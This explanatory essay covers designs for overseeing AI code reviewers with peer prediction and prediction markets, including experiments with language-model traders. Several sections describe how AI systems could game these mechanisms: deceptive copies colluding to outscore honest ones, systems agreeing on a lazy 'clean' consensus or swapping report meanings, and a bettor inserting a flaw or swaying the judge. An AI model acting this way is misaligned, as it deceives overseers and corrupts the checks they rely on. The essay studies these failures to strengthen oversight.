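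In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues explain the intuition with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, though 3 seems obvious. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has little reason to expect anyone to say 4. So a person who can't solve the puzzle can still learn something about who understands it by checking how well people predict each other's answers.

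### How well peer prediction works on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, using the known answers only to check the results. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

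In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. When the copies were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the judge's direct ratings were worse than random guessing at identifying the honest copies. Peer prediction still worked with experts more than 100 times smaller than the copies. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on A's report to predict B's. A misleading report then makes the prediction much worse, which lowers A's score more.

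The method's claimed resistance to deception depends on whether other systems are also deceiving. One theorem shows that a system cannot gain by lying if the others are honest and everyone shares a prior. A second allows different priors if the pool of systems and experts is large and their priors come from the same population. Neither theorem covers collusion. In groups of four copies with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

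The scores are also a weak guide to whether a particular answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 for one with 3 billion and −0.16 for one with 7 billion, compared with 0.24 for a direct judge with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are always low when one of the variables is binary, but this doesn't explain the negative ones. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across categories of mathematics questions and −0.56 in general knowledge.

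A more basic problem is that A has no reason to report a flaw that only A can find. If B's analysis can't detect such flaws, A's discovery doesn't help the expert predict B's report, so A earns nothing for it. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that A can never be sure it is the only one who knows about a flaw, but they regard this as a rule of thumb. The problem is serious for oversight because the most capable system's findings are the hardest for an overseer to get elsewhere.

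### When every system gives the same answer

Rewarding agreement has a worse flaw. If A and B report "clean" for every change without reading it, they match and earn a point every time, while honest reports would match only 68 percent of the time. Once B always reports "clean", A earns the most by doing the same. This can happen without coordination, since two copies of one model may have the same default answer.

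Peer prediction can prevent this if the expert adapts. An expert that notices that B always reports "clean" will predict that report with certainty before seeing A's, so A will earn no points. But an expert that keeps using the honest probabilities in the table would give each system 2.8 points per change, compared with an average of about 0.4 for honest reports. Qiu and colleagues' design includes a reward that would encourage experts to adapt, but their experiments did not use it.

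If both systems consistently report "clean" when they find a flaw and "flaw" when they don't, their reports predict each other as well as before, so even an expert that adapts can't detect the swap. The overseer needs an outside check on what the reports mean, such as random audits. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) suggests combining questions that have known answers with others scored by peers, which makes payments less variable. An overseer could audit 5 percent of the reviews and use peer prediction for the rest, which would reduce the need for payoffs 20 times the usual size.

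### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that uses its last report in place of the truth. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give a probability for X. After each report, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last few traders receive a flat fee, and each earlier trader receives what a logarithmic market scoring rule would pay on average if the last report were the true probability of X.

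In the earlier example of that rule, A moved the price from 0.5 to 0.8 and stood to gain 47.0 points if there was a flaw or lose 91.6 if there was not. If the last report in a self-settling market is 0.9, A earns 33.1 points for the same move (0.9 × 47.0 − 0.1 × 91.6).

If A reports honestly and later traders believe it, A's best estimate of the last report is its own probability. Later evidence may move the last report above or below that, but A cannot predict which. A might still be tempted to exaggerate, because later traders will take its report into account, and two confident reports that roughly agree pay more than two uncertain ones that agree exactly. The market therefore needs enough later traders with their own evidence to limit A's influence on the last report. Under Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, six more reports after A's are enough to make honesty strictly the best strategy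 for A if every analysis is right 80 percent of the time.

However, the proof assumes a common prior and six analyses with independent errors, and the errors of six copies of one model are unlikely to be independent. Repeating the previous report earns nothing, so traders have less reason to settle into a lazy consensus than if they were paid for agreeing. Such a consensus is still an equilibrium, and a trader who moved the market to a false probability would profit if everyone afterwards repeated it. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market in practice.

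An ordinary market that settles on its closing price is a weaker option. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* compares it to a bubble, because the tickets have no value beyond what traders expect others to pay. The replication market predicted 75 percent of the results correctly, but its traders had expected the bets to settle on real replications rather than the closing price. A market could also settle on a survey of people who did not trade. *Incentives for Federated Learning* shows that this encourages honesty if the answers are informative and independent of the trades, but it may be hard to keep traders out of the survey.

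*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence to settle bets. Traders can submit evidence as well as bets, and the market closes after a set number of evidence submissions. A lottery then picks the winning answer, and answers with more support are more likely to win. Traders are paid separately for good evidence, and the payment is highest when the market is most uncertain, so a system that doesn't bet still has a reason to share what it found.

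The lottery limits how much a trader can gain by withholding evidence, but it makes the ruling less reliable. Suppose the market closes after 100 pieces and A holds 5. If the lottery's randomness is set to 0.5 on Hossain and colleagues' scale, A can change the probability of either ruling by at most 0.05 by withholding evidence. But even if all 100 pieces support "flaw", the ruling will be "flaw" only 88 percent of the time, so no ticket on X is worth more than 0.88.

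The design suits Hossain and colleagues' main example, finding the best of several language models at a task. In that example, each piece of evidence is a test question that some models answer correctly and others don't. The design suits X less well, because the market counts every piece of evidence equally, while one working attack should outweigh 99 tests that found nothing.

Someone also has to check the evidence, and traders would be biased. A trader who holds tickets on X would want to approve only evidence for X, and one who plans to bet later would want to reject all evidence, because accepted evidence reduces what later bets can earn. Hossain and colleagues give the job to an AI judge. Traders can stake money to challenge its decisions, and they lose the stake if the judge rejects the challenge. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is still a single point of failure.

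### Claims that no observation can settle

Some claims would stay unsettled however long the overseer waited. One example is the claim that at least one configuration of the program is safe against every possible attack. A successful attack rules out only one configuration, and no number of failed attacks proves that a configuration is safe.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would turn a bet on such a claim into a game. The buyer of a ticket names one or more configurations, the opponent names attacks, and someone runs the attacks. The buyer wins if at least one configuration withstands them all. The ticket's price is what traders will pay to play as the buyer.

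In their theoretical market, every price converges. It approaches 1 if some program can win the buyer's side against every opposing program. But a claim can be true even if no program can find the winning move, and then the price need not approach 1. The price also depends on the cost of playing, which may be much higher for one side. A low price could mean that a safe configuration is unlikely to exist, or only that it is hard to find.

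The game doesn't help with a claim such as "the programmer put the flaw there on purpose", because no test can settle what the programmer intended. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh discuss a similar example, "Bob committed the crime". No future observation will reveal the answer directly, but Bob's guilt or innocence affects the chances of things people can observe, such as office supplies going missing after someone hires him. They leave open how to settle such bets. An overseer could instead have A and B bet on consequences, such as whether an audit will find similar flaws in the programmer's other work.

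### Bettors who can influence the result

A ticket gives its holder a reason to make the claim come true. Suppose A thinks the programmer's code has only a 0.1 probability of containing a flaw, but A can edit the code before the audit. If A could insert a flaw that the audit would find nine times in ten, a ticket on X would be worth about 0.9 to A. An offer to pay that much would forecast the audit well, but it would reflect A's plan to insert a flaw, not what A found in the code.

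A could also try to influence the judge instead of changing the code. If it expects to persuade the judge to rule "flaw" 70 percent of the time, whatever the truth, it should pay up to 0.7 per ticket. If A holds 100 tickets, raising the chance of that ruling from 0.1 to 0.7 is worth 60 points to it. Bets can also discourage openness. If B has sold tickets on X and later finds a flaw, it will lose money by telling the auditor.

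The overseer can reduce these incentives by keeping stakes small, fixing the version of the code before betting starts, and hiding the bets from the judge. To test whether A expects to influence the ruling, the overseer can offer it two tickets on the same code. The first is settled by a judge who will hear from A, and the second by an equally accurate auditor whom A cannot contact. If A pays 0.7 for the first and 0.1 for the second, most of the first price comes from A's confidence that it can sway the judge.

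## What AI systems learn from each other's trades

In the earlier example of a subsidised market, B worked out from A's trade that A's analysis had returned "flaw", so it lowered the price only to 0.5. From its own result alone, B would have put the probability at 0.2 and lowered the price to that. The no-trade theorem depends on the same kind of inference. In experiments so far, language models mostly make the simple inferences of this kind and miss the harder ones.

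### A market with three traders

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran the most direct test. Three language models took turns to trade under the logarithmic market scoring rule, betting on whether a company's quarterly profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed 1 million. Each fact was equally likely to be Yes or No, independently of the others. Every trader knew how the facts determined the answer and which facts the others had seen, but not what they had learned. Galanis used four structures:

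| Structure | The ticket pays 1 if | Each trader sees | The actual facts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are Yes | its own fact | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1 |
| Medium | all three are Yes | its own fact | Yes, Yes, No | 0 |
| Hard | all three are Yes | its own fact | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1 |
| Very hard | exactly two are Yes | the other two facts | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0 |

In every structure, traders who pooled their facts would know the answer for certain.

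In the easy structure, the first trader sees a Yes. The ticket pays if at least one of the other two facts is also Yes, which has a probability of 0.75, so the trader moves the price to 0.75. It would have moved the price to 0.25 if it had seen a No, so the second trader can tell from the price that the first fact is Yes. Its own fact is Yes too, so it moves the price to 1, and the third trader has no reason to change it.

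The very hard structure is a version of the dirty-faces puzzle. Three children have dirty faces, and each can see the other two but not their own. A teacher announces that at least one face is dirty, then asks each child in turn whether they know if their own face is dirty. The first two say they don't know. The third can work out that her face is dirty. If it were clean, the second child would have known that their own face was dirty, because the first child would be unsure only if they saw a dirty face.

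The reasoning in the market is similar:

1. The first trader sees that the second and third facts are Yes. The ticket pays only if the first fact is No, so the trader sets the price at 0.5. It would have done the same after seeing one Yes and one No, but after seeing two Noes it would have set the price at 0. Everyone now knows that the second and third facts are not both No.
2. The second trader sees that the first and third facts are Yes, and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third fact had been No, the second trader would have known from step 1 that the second fact was Yes. Exactly two facts would then have been Yes, and it would have moved the price to 1.
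3. The third trader sees that the first and second facts are Yes. Since the second trader did not move the price to 1, the third fact must be Yes as well. The ticket is worthless, and the price should fall to 0.

The third trader's decisive evidence is a trade that did not happen.

### Why the price should reach the truth

All four tickets are separable, a condition from a 2012 theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky. A ticket is separable if trading cannot get stuck at any price, whatever the probabilities of the possible states. Trading is stuck at a price v when every trader's expected value for the ticket is v in every state that has a positive probability, but the ticket is not worth v in at least one of those states.

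For example, suppose two traders each toss a fair coin in private, and a ticket pays 1 if the coins match. Each trader expects the ticket to pay 0.5 on average, whatever its own coin shows, so neither has a reason to move the price from 0.5. Yet together they know whether the coins match. If the ticket instead pays only when both coins show heads, it is separable, and a trader whose coin shows tails knows that it is worthless.

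While the value of a separable ticket is still uncertain, at any price there is some possible state in which a trader can expect to profit by moving the price. The other traders learn something about what that trader knows from whether it does so. The operator's possible loss is limited, so traders can't keep making such profits forever. Ostrovsky proved that in any Nash equilibrium the price converges to the ticket's true value, whatever the starting price. His theorem allows unlimited trading, and Galanis's markets had at most nine rounds. But traders who care only about their current trade, and know this about each other, would need only three rounds.

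### What the models did

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, small enough to run locally, to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Of the twelve teams, eight had three copies of one model and four had a mixture of models. In the median market, the final price implied a probability for the right answer of almost 1 in the easy and medium structures, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the very hard one. A trader that ignored the others would also set a price of 0.5 in the very hard structure.

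The least capable teams drifted towards a price of about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard structures, although the ticket was worth 1 in the hard structure and 0 in the very hard one. This made them look better in the hard structure than the most capable teams, whose prices stayed near 0.5. An overseer who tested only the hard structure might have concluded that the weaker models were better at reading trades.

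The traders lost £46 each on average, but they would have gained £25 each if every price had reached the truth. Their combined profit in this kind of market depends only on the starting and final prices, so a minority of badly wrong final prices must have outweighed the many good ones. More capable teams made fewer of these errors, though the accuracy of the median market barely changed with capability.

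Accuracy didn't detectably change when traders could post public comments, had more rounds, or were told to plan for all their trades instead of just the current one. Traders in another 1,728 markets read a summary of the earlier results before they began, and this didn't help either. In the harder structures, trading often failed to bring the price to the truth, although Ostrovsky's theorem implies that trading alone should do so and that comments therefore shouldn't matter. Honest comments would have settled the answer at once in those structures.

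The comments probably didn't help because the traders kept so much to themselves. Their public comments averaged 40 words and the private notes they wrote alongside them averaged 83.5. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's facts, withheld them or lied about them. Traders were most secretive in round 1 and more honest in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, so this looks at first like a clever plan to stay silent until the end. But round 6 also brought more honesty in nine-round markets, where the trader still had another turn. In those markets the first and second traders made their last trades in rounds 7 and 8, when honesty could no longer cost them anything, and they were not detectably more honest then. The models seem to have responded to the round numbers without working out when their own secrets stopped being valuable.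 (The third trader always acted in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so its position may also explain part of the pattern.)

An overseer should expect some secrecy in any market like this, because a trader earns more when others don't already know what it knows.

### Stronger models and the hardest structure

Galanis ran another 576 markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every one of the 144 markets in the medium structure ended within 0.1 of the truth, as did 81 percent in the easy structure and 51 percent in the hard one. The very hard structure showed a different kind of change:

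| Final price in the very hard structure | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the truth | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| More than 0.9 from the truth | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

The stronger models made fewer confident mistakes but found the answer no more often.

However, a price may stay near 0.5 because a trader doubts the other traders' reasoning, and not only because it fails to reason itself. The third trader can draw a firm conclusion from an unmoved price only if the second trader would have moved it when it had the chance. Suppose the third trader thinks the second would notice a chance to move the price to 1 only 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the unmoved price then lowers the probability that the ticket pays from 0.5 to 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. This reasoning is correct,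 but Galanis's classification would count the market as stuck near 0.5. One could separate the two explanations by pairing a model with two programmed traders and telling it that they never miss an inference.

Another experiment suggests that the reasoning is part of the problem. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) gave models dirty-faces puzzles with ten people. Most of the models solved the standard version, even when the researchers replaced the children with, for example, gymnasts who wanted to know if they had reached a final. But when each person could see only a random selection of the others, the standard formula no longer applied and every model's accuracy fell sharply. This fits Galanis's observation that no trader seemed to recognise the dirty-faces puzzle in the very hard market, although the models could describe it fairly accurately in a separate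 conversation.

Stronger models have appeared since April, but no one seems to have published results for them in the very hard structure. Models went quickly from often failing in the medium structure to scoring perfectly, so the newer ones may also exceed the 0.5 that earlier models reached in the very hard one.

### Ignoring other bettors, or following them too closely

Economists have long studied people's failure to infer what others know from how they act. In an auction for an object that is worth the same to everyone, such as an oil field, the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated its value. Bidders who don't allow for this pay too much, which is called the winner's curse. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports the same mistake in GPT-4o. In every version of the auction where the highest bidder paid its own bid, the winners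 lost money on average.

*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses "cursed" players, who treat other players' actions as unrelated to those players' private information. If A is completely cursed, it still values a ticket on X at 0.8 after B offers to sell one. If A is only partly cursed, giving 40 percent weight to that value and 60 percent to the correct value of 0.5, it values the ticket at 0.62 and still buys at 0.5. Experience seems to help people somewhat, though managers from construction firms did no better than students in one laboratory auction.

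A system can also give too much weight to others' choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had thousands of copies of each of 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48, judging them by title and lyrics. Some copies chose independently, while others chose one after another and saw a running count of recommendations for each song. For all 13 models, when songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 copies' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to the independent copies did. In an earlier experiment with people and real music, popular choices usually moved back towards the songs people liked on their own, but the models' choices did not reliably do so. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the most popular songs were listed first.

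Following the crowd was not necessarily a mistake for the copies, because songs have no right answer and the copies had nothing at stake, but in a bet it could lose a lot of money. Suppose A finds a flaw and moves the price to 0.8. B and C have found nothing either way, and B leaves the price there. If C counts A's move and B's acceptance as two independent "flaw" results, it will raise the price to 0.94, although only A has any evidence.

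### Markets where nobody has private evidence

Language models did much better in a market that didn't require them to learn from each other. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), a Caltech-led study, used a market in which people are known to create bubbles. Traders could hold shares or cash for 30 periods. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5 percent interest. The experimenters bought back each share for 14 at the end. These terms made a share worth 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 equaled the interest on 14 in cash.

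Henning and colleagues filled each market with 20 copies of one model and measured the average squared gap between the price and 14, the asset's fundamental value. The gap was 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.8 for GPT-4o and 26 for GPT-3.5. It was about 430 for the average price across 19 markets of human traders. Three other markets mixed six models. The price stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a smaller bubble than human traders typically produce.

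This doesn't conflict with Galanis's results. Everyone could calculate the shares' value of 14 from the instructions, so a model could price them correctly without inferring what information other traders had. It only had to do the arithmetic and avoid guessing that others would pay more.

Some models do make that guess. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a different market, in which six agents forecast the price of an asset and earned more for accurate forecasts. The price in each period was

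(average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent. The asset was worth 60. But if all six agents keep forecasting 100, the price comes out at 98.1, and each earns about 93 percent of the maximum reward. An agent can thus know that the asset is worth 60 and still do well by forecasting 100.

Some models produced large bubbles when trading only with their own copies, while others kept prices near 60. When Saxena and colleagues mixed the models, the same set-up sometimes produced stable prices and sometimes repeated bubbles. The most advanced models stayed near the true value among their own copies but began to follow trends when surrounded by trend-followers. They had learned how the others would behave and used this to earn more, which sometimes made prices less stable. An overseer would therefore have been badly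 wrong to treat their forecasts as estimates of the asset's value.

### When one system has reasoned further

A and B may also disagree after reading the same code, because one has thought about it for longer. The standard theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a bettor knows everything that follows from its evidence. Whether a program has a certain flaw usually follows from its code, so an ideal reasoner that had read the code would give X a probability of 0 or 1.

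Unequal reasoning alone doesn't give A and B a reason to bet. If B knows that A has done more analysis, B should treat A's findings as a private signal, and the usual argument against betting applies. Unequal reasoning leads to a bet only if at least one side underestimates what the other has worked out, or if someone subsidises the market.

With a subsidy, trades can pass the results of reasoning to those who couldn't do it themselves. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, studied simulated markets in which each trader had the same public data and a private clue of its own, but some could analyse the public data more thoroughly. As more traders adopted the stronger forecasting model, seeing the price became 12.4 percent more useful to an observer with little computing power and 6.8 percent less useful to one with a lot. The weaker observer gained from analysis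 that the price now reflected. The stronger observer could already do that analysis, and it learned less from the price about the private clues because traders with better forecasts relied on their clues less.

Actual language models showed a small effect of the same kind. When Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial data and the same hypothetical private estimate, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6 percent less in response to the estimate. A more capable reviewer's trades might therefore reveal slightly less of the information that only it had seen.

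In the simulated markets, the benefit of upgrading to the stronger model also fell by 44 percent as more traders adopted it, because each could learn the others' calculations from the price. In the software example, B has less reason to study the code carefully if it can read A's conclusion from the price. An overseer who wants two full reviews should have both systems finish their reviews before the market opens.

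### Equal computing power as a source of instability

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng argue that trade comes from equal computing power. In their model, two players play an ordinary game over and over. Each player commits in advance to an endless sequence of moves and receives its long-run average payoff. The sequence repeats a pattern, and the length of that pattern is the player's computing power. Li and Deng first assume that each player has to use all its power, so a player with power 3 repeats a pattern of exactly three moves.

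Their main example is Matching Pennies. Both players show heads (H) or tails (T). The first player gets 1 point if the coins match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. If the first repeats HT and the second repeats HTT, each move in one pattern meets each move in the other exactly once over six rounds, so only the proportions of heads and tails matter. Both players average 1/2 point per round. The first could raise its average to 2/3 by always showing tails, a gain of 1/6. As the patterns grow longer, the players can choose proportions closer to half heads and half tails, so the possible gain from switching shrinks towards zero and they approach a Nash equilibrium.

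If both patterns have the same length, each move in one always meets the same move in the other. One player must be averaging 1/2 or less, and it could win every round by switching to a pattern made of the best replies to the other's moves. Switching would raise its average by at least 1/2, however long the patterns are.

Li and Deng prove a general version for two players whose computing power grows without limit and whose relative difference in power shrinks to zero. Such players can approach an equilibrium in every finite game if and only if, from some point on, their power is never exactly equal. If players can also choose shorter patterns than their power allows, one of them can always gain at least 1/3 by switching in Matching Pennies, so no equilibrium is possible.

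They call this an inversion of the no-trade theorem because the trade comes from the players being alike, when it usually comes from differences between people. By "trade", though, they mean that the players never settle on an equilibrium. Nobody in the game has private evidence or bets on a fact. The result also depends on the players having no secret source of randomness. If each chose its pattern by private coin tosses, neither could expect more than 1/2 by switching, and an equilibrium would exist even with patterns of equal length. Language models usually pick their words at random, so two equally powerful models could randomize their choices in this way. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect equally capable systems to bet more on X.

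### Bets on what nobody has proved yet

The Dutch book test described earlier is too strict for an overseer judging whether a system's odds are sensible before it has finished reasoning. A provable mathematical claim is true in every possible outcome, so a system that sells a ticket on it for 0.6 is certain to lose 0.4. By that standard, even reasonable uncertainty about an unproved theorem is inconsistent.

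Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a less demanding standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a reasoner that publishes daily prices for tickets on mathematical claims, while a separate process slowly proves more theorems. Traders can buy and sell at those prices, but each trader must be a program that decides its orders reasonably quickly (in polynomial time), and its orders must change smoothly with the prices.

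On any day, many labellings of the claims as true or false are consistent with what has been proved so far. A trader's holdings have a value under each of these labellings. The trader exploits the reasoner if, across all days and such labellings, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains have no limit. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit it.

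Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it considers more traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which their combined orders would gain almost nothing, however the claims are labelled true or false. Such prices always exist because orders change smoothly with prices. They prove that the reasoner's probabilities settle over time and become consistent in the limit. The reasoner can also learn patterns long before it sees proofs. For example, it should eventually assign about a 10 percent probability to the claim that a particular, extremely distant digit of π is 7, unless a fast program can find a pattern in such digits.

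The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the criterion guarantees good prices only in the long run, so an overseer can't use it to check whether A's price of 0.8 is right today. But the overseer can borrow the idea of testing A against simple traders. Suppose A prices X at 0.8 for every change from a certain team, and audits find flaws in only half of them. A program that reads only the team's name and sells at 0.8 would gain 0.3 per ticket on average. In that case, A has missed a pattern it could easily have found, even if it can't fully analyze the code.

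Two reasoners that meet the criterion and see the same proofs will eventually agree on every claim those proofs settle. Until then they can disagree even if they have the same axioms, so a disagreement is not enough to show that they have different evidence about the world.

### Reading a trade after a missed inference

If two AI systems bet only because neither considered why the other was willing to, the bet reveals something about their evidence but doesn't indicate that their priors differ. A bettor that ignores the other side's motives in this way, called a cursed bettor, trades on its own posterior. Its trades may therefore reveal its private signal more directly than those of a bettor that has already taken the others into account.

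In a subsidised market, the overseer needs to know which kind of bettor B is. Suppose both systems start at 0.5 with independent evidence, A moves the price to 0.8, and B trades last. The right estimate for the overseer depends on how B used A's trade:

| B's final price | Overseer's estimate if B allowed for A's trade | Overseer's estimate if B ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
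| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

In the second column, the final price already includes A's evidence. In the third, it includes only B's evidence, so the overseer has to add A's log-odds of 1.39. A final price of 0.5 could mean that B found evidence against a flaw, or that B found nothing and ignored A.

The overseer can test this by giving copies of B the same code and different trading histories. Suppose some copies see A move the price to 0.8 and others see A move it to 0.2, a difference of 2.77 in log-odds. If the first group finishes at 0.67 on average and the second at 0.33, their prices differ by about 1.39 in log-odds. B is then giving A's trades about half the weight it should, provided the copies believe the histories.

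A price that nobody moves is harder to interpret. In Galanis's very hard structure, the three traders together had enough information to settle the question, but an outsider who saw a price of 0.5 might not have been able to tell that market from one in which nobody knew anything. Before concluding from an unmoved price that the systems know nothing, the overseer should ask each one privately what it has seen.

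## Telling different priors from different evidence

Asking each system what it has seen also helps when A and B go on disagreeing. If they have seen different evidence, sharing it should bring them together. If they started from different priors, it won't. An overseer can find out which by recording each system's probability for X and then taking three steps:

1. Tell each system the other's probability and let both revise, for several rounds.
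2. Have them exchange their evidence, including their reasoning about the code.
3. Measure the gap that remains, in log-odds.

### The gap in log-odds

Suppose A's prior for X is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. Both then see a scanner's report of a flaw, and both think this report is four times as likely if there is a flaw as if there isn't. A second, independent scanner later also reports a flaw.

| | A | B | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
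|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reports | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.69 |
| After one report | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 1.69 |
| After two reports | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 1.69 |

Each report adds 1.39 to both systems' log-odds, so the gap between their log-odds stays the same even as their probabilities converge. An overseer who watched only the probabilities would think the systems were settling their differences, but the original disagreement will show up again on the next software change. A gap in log-odds that stays constant while the systems share evidence therefore suggests that their disagreement comes from their priors.

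Sharing private evidence, by contrast, removes the part of the gap that the evidence caused. Suppose A and B have the same priors as before, 0.7 and 0.3, but A's own analysis returned "flaw" (a likelihood ratio of 4) and B's returned "clean" (a ratio of 1/4). Before sharing, their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, a gap of about 4.5 in natural log-odds. Once they share their results, the two ratios cancel and they return to their priors. About 2.8 of the gap came from evidence and 1.7 from priors.

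The test is worth running even when the systems seem to agree. Suppose A's prior probability of a flaw is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, and each runs an analysis that is right 70 percent of the time. If A's analysis returns "clean" and B's returns "flaw", both systems will report 0.5. When they share their evidence, the two results cancel and the systems return to 0.7 and 0.3.

With language models, the gap will never be perfectly constant, because their answers vary from run to run and they don't update accurately. The overseer should average over many runs before drawing conclusions from a small change.

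### When the systems weigh the evidence differently

The test also assumes that A and B agree on how reliable the scanner is. Suppose A thinks it is right 90 percent of the time and B thinks 80 percent. A "flaw" report then adds 2.20 to A's log-odds and only 1.39 to B's, so the gap between them grows from 1.69 to 2.51. A "clean" report instead shrinks the gap to 0.88. If A and B had both started at 0.5, the same "flaw" report would have moved them to 0.9 and 0.8.

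Strictly speaking, this is still a difference in priors. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), agents who truly shared a prior would also assign the same probabilities to all the ways of weighing evidence. The overseer still needs to separate the two disagreements because they have different remedies. The scanner's track record can show how often it errs, but is little help in estimating how often this team writes flawed code.

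The overseer can separate different priors from different evidence by showing fresh copies of both systems the opposite report. In the example, the gap is 2.51 after "flaw" and 0.88 after "clean", and the average is 1.69, which is the gap between the priors. This works if each system thinks the scanner errs equally often on flawed and clean code, and if the copies believe the report. Otherwise, the overseer can ask each system how often the scanner would report "flaw" on flawed code and on clean code. If the answers don't match how far the system's probability moved, the system may be updating incorrectly.

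### Exchanging probabilities alone

Step 1 takes almost no effort, and in theory it should often be enough. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of evidence will reach the same posterior if they keep announcing their probabilities and revising them. Each announcement either rules out a possibility for the listener or gives the listener no new information. There are only finitely many possibilities to rule out, so the announcements eventually become uninformative. The posteriors are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

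On the way there, though, the two agents can look exactly as if they had different priors. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number of rounds there is an example in which both agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last round and then suddenly agree. Here is a small case, simplified from one in their later paper *Rational Dialogues* (2023). A and B share a prior on which 36 cases are equally likely, and each gets a result of 1 or 2:

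| | B's result is 1 | B's result is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's result is 1 | 3 with a flaw, 1 without | no cases |
| A's result is 2 | 8 without a flaw | 24 with a flaw |

Suppose both results are 1. A announces 3/4, and B learns nothing from this because A would announce 3/4 after either result. B has 3 flawed cases out of 12, so it announces 1/4. A repeats 3/4. After three announcements, the systems are still 2.2 apart in log-odds. But if A's result had been 2, A would have inferred from B's 1/4 that the code was clean and dropped to 0. Since A stayed at 3/4, B infers that A's result was 1 and moves to 3/4.

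*Rational Dialogues* proves that two rational agents with a common prior could produce any finite list of alternating probabilities, given some pattern of evidence, as long as when one announces 0 or 1, the other agrees at once. So unless a transcript of announced probabilities violates that condition, it can't prove that A and B have different priors. Proving that requires the exchange of evidence in step 2.

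Agreement in step 1 doesn't prove much either. In the earlier example, where two traders have a coin each and a ticket pays if the coins match, both would announce 0.5 forever, even though showing each other the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their process takes the agents in one step to the probability they would have reached by pooling their evidence, essentially because different evidence nearly always produces a different number, so each agent can infer the other's evidence from the number announced. This is less reassuring for language models, which tend to round, so a model may say 0.8 for a hundred different reasons.

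### How long agreement takes

Aaronson proved that two agents who share a prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. He had suspected that honest people go on disagreeing because agreement would take far too many messages. A and B need at most 1,000 messages to get within 0.1 of each other with 90 percent probability, and at most 64 to get within 0.25 with 75 percent probability. The limit is the same whether the systems have read ten lines of code or ten million.

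The proof tracks the average square of the estimates over everything the prior allows. While the agents are still likely to disagree by more than ε, the listener's estimate after each message differs from the speaker's by more than ε in at least a fraction δ of cases. Nobody can predict the direction of the difference, so the estimates spread out and their average square rises by more than δε² per message. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square can't exceed 1, which limits the number of such messages. The agents can also just say whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" relative to what a bystander who had heard only the conversation would estimate, but the proven limit is then a few thousand times larger.

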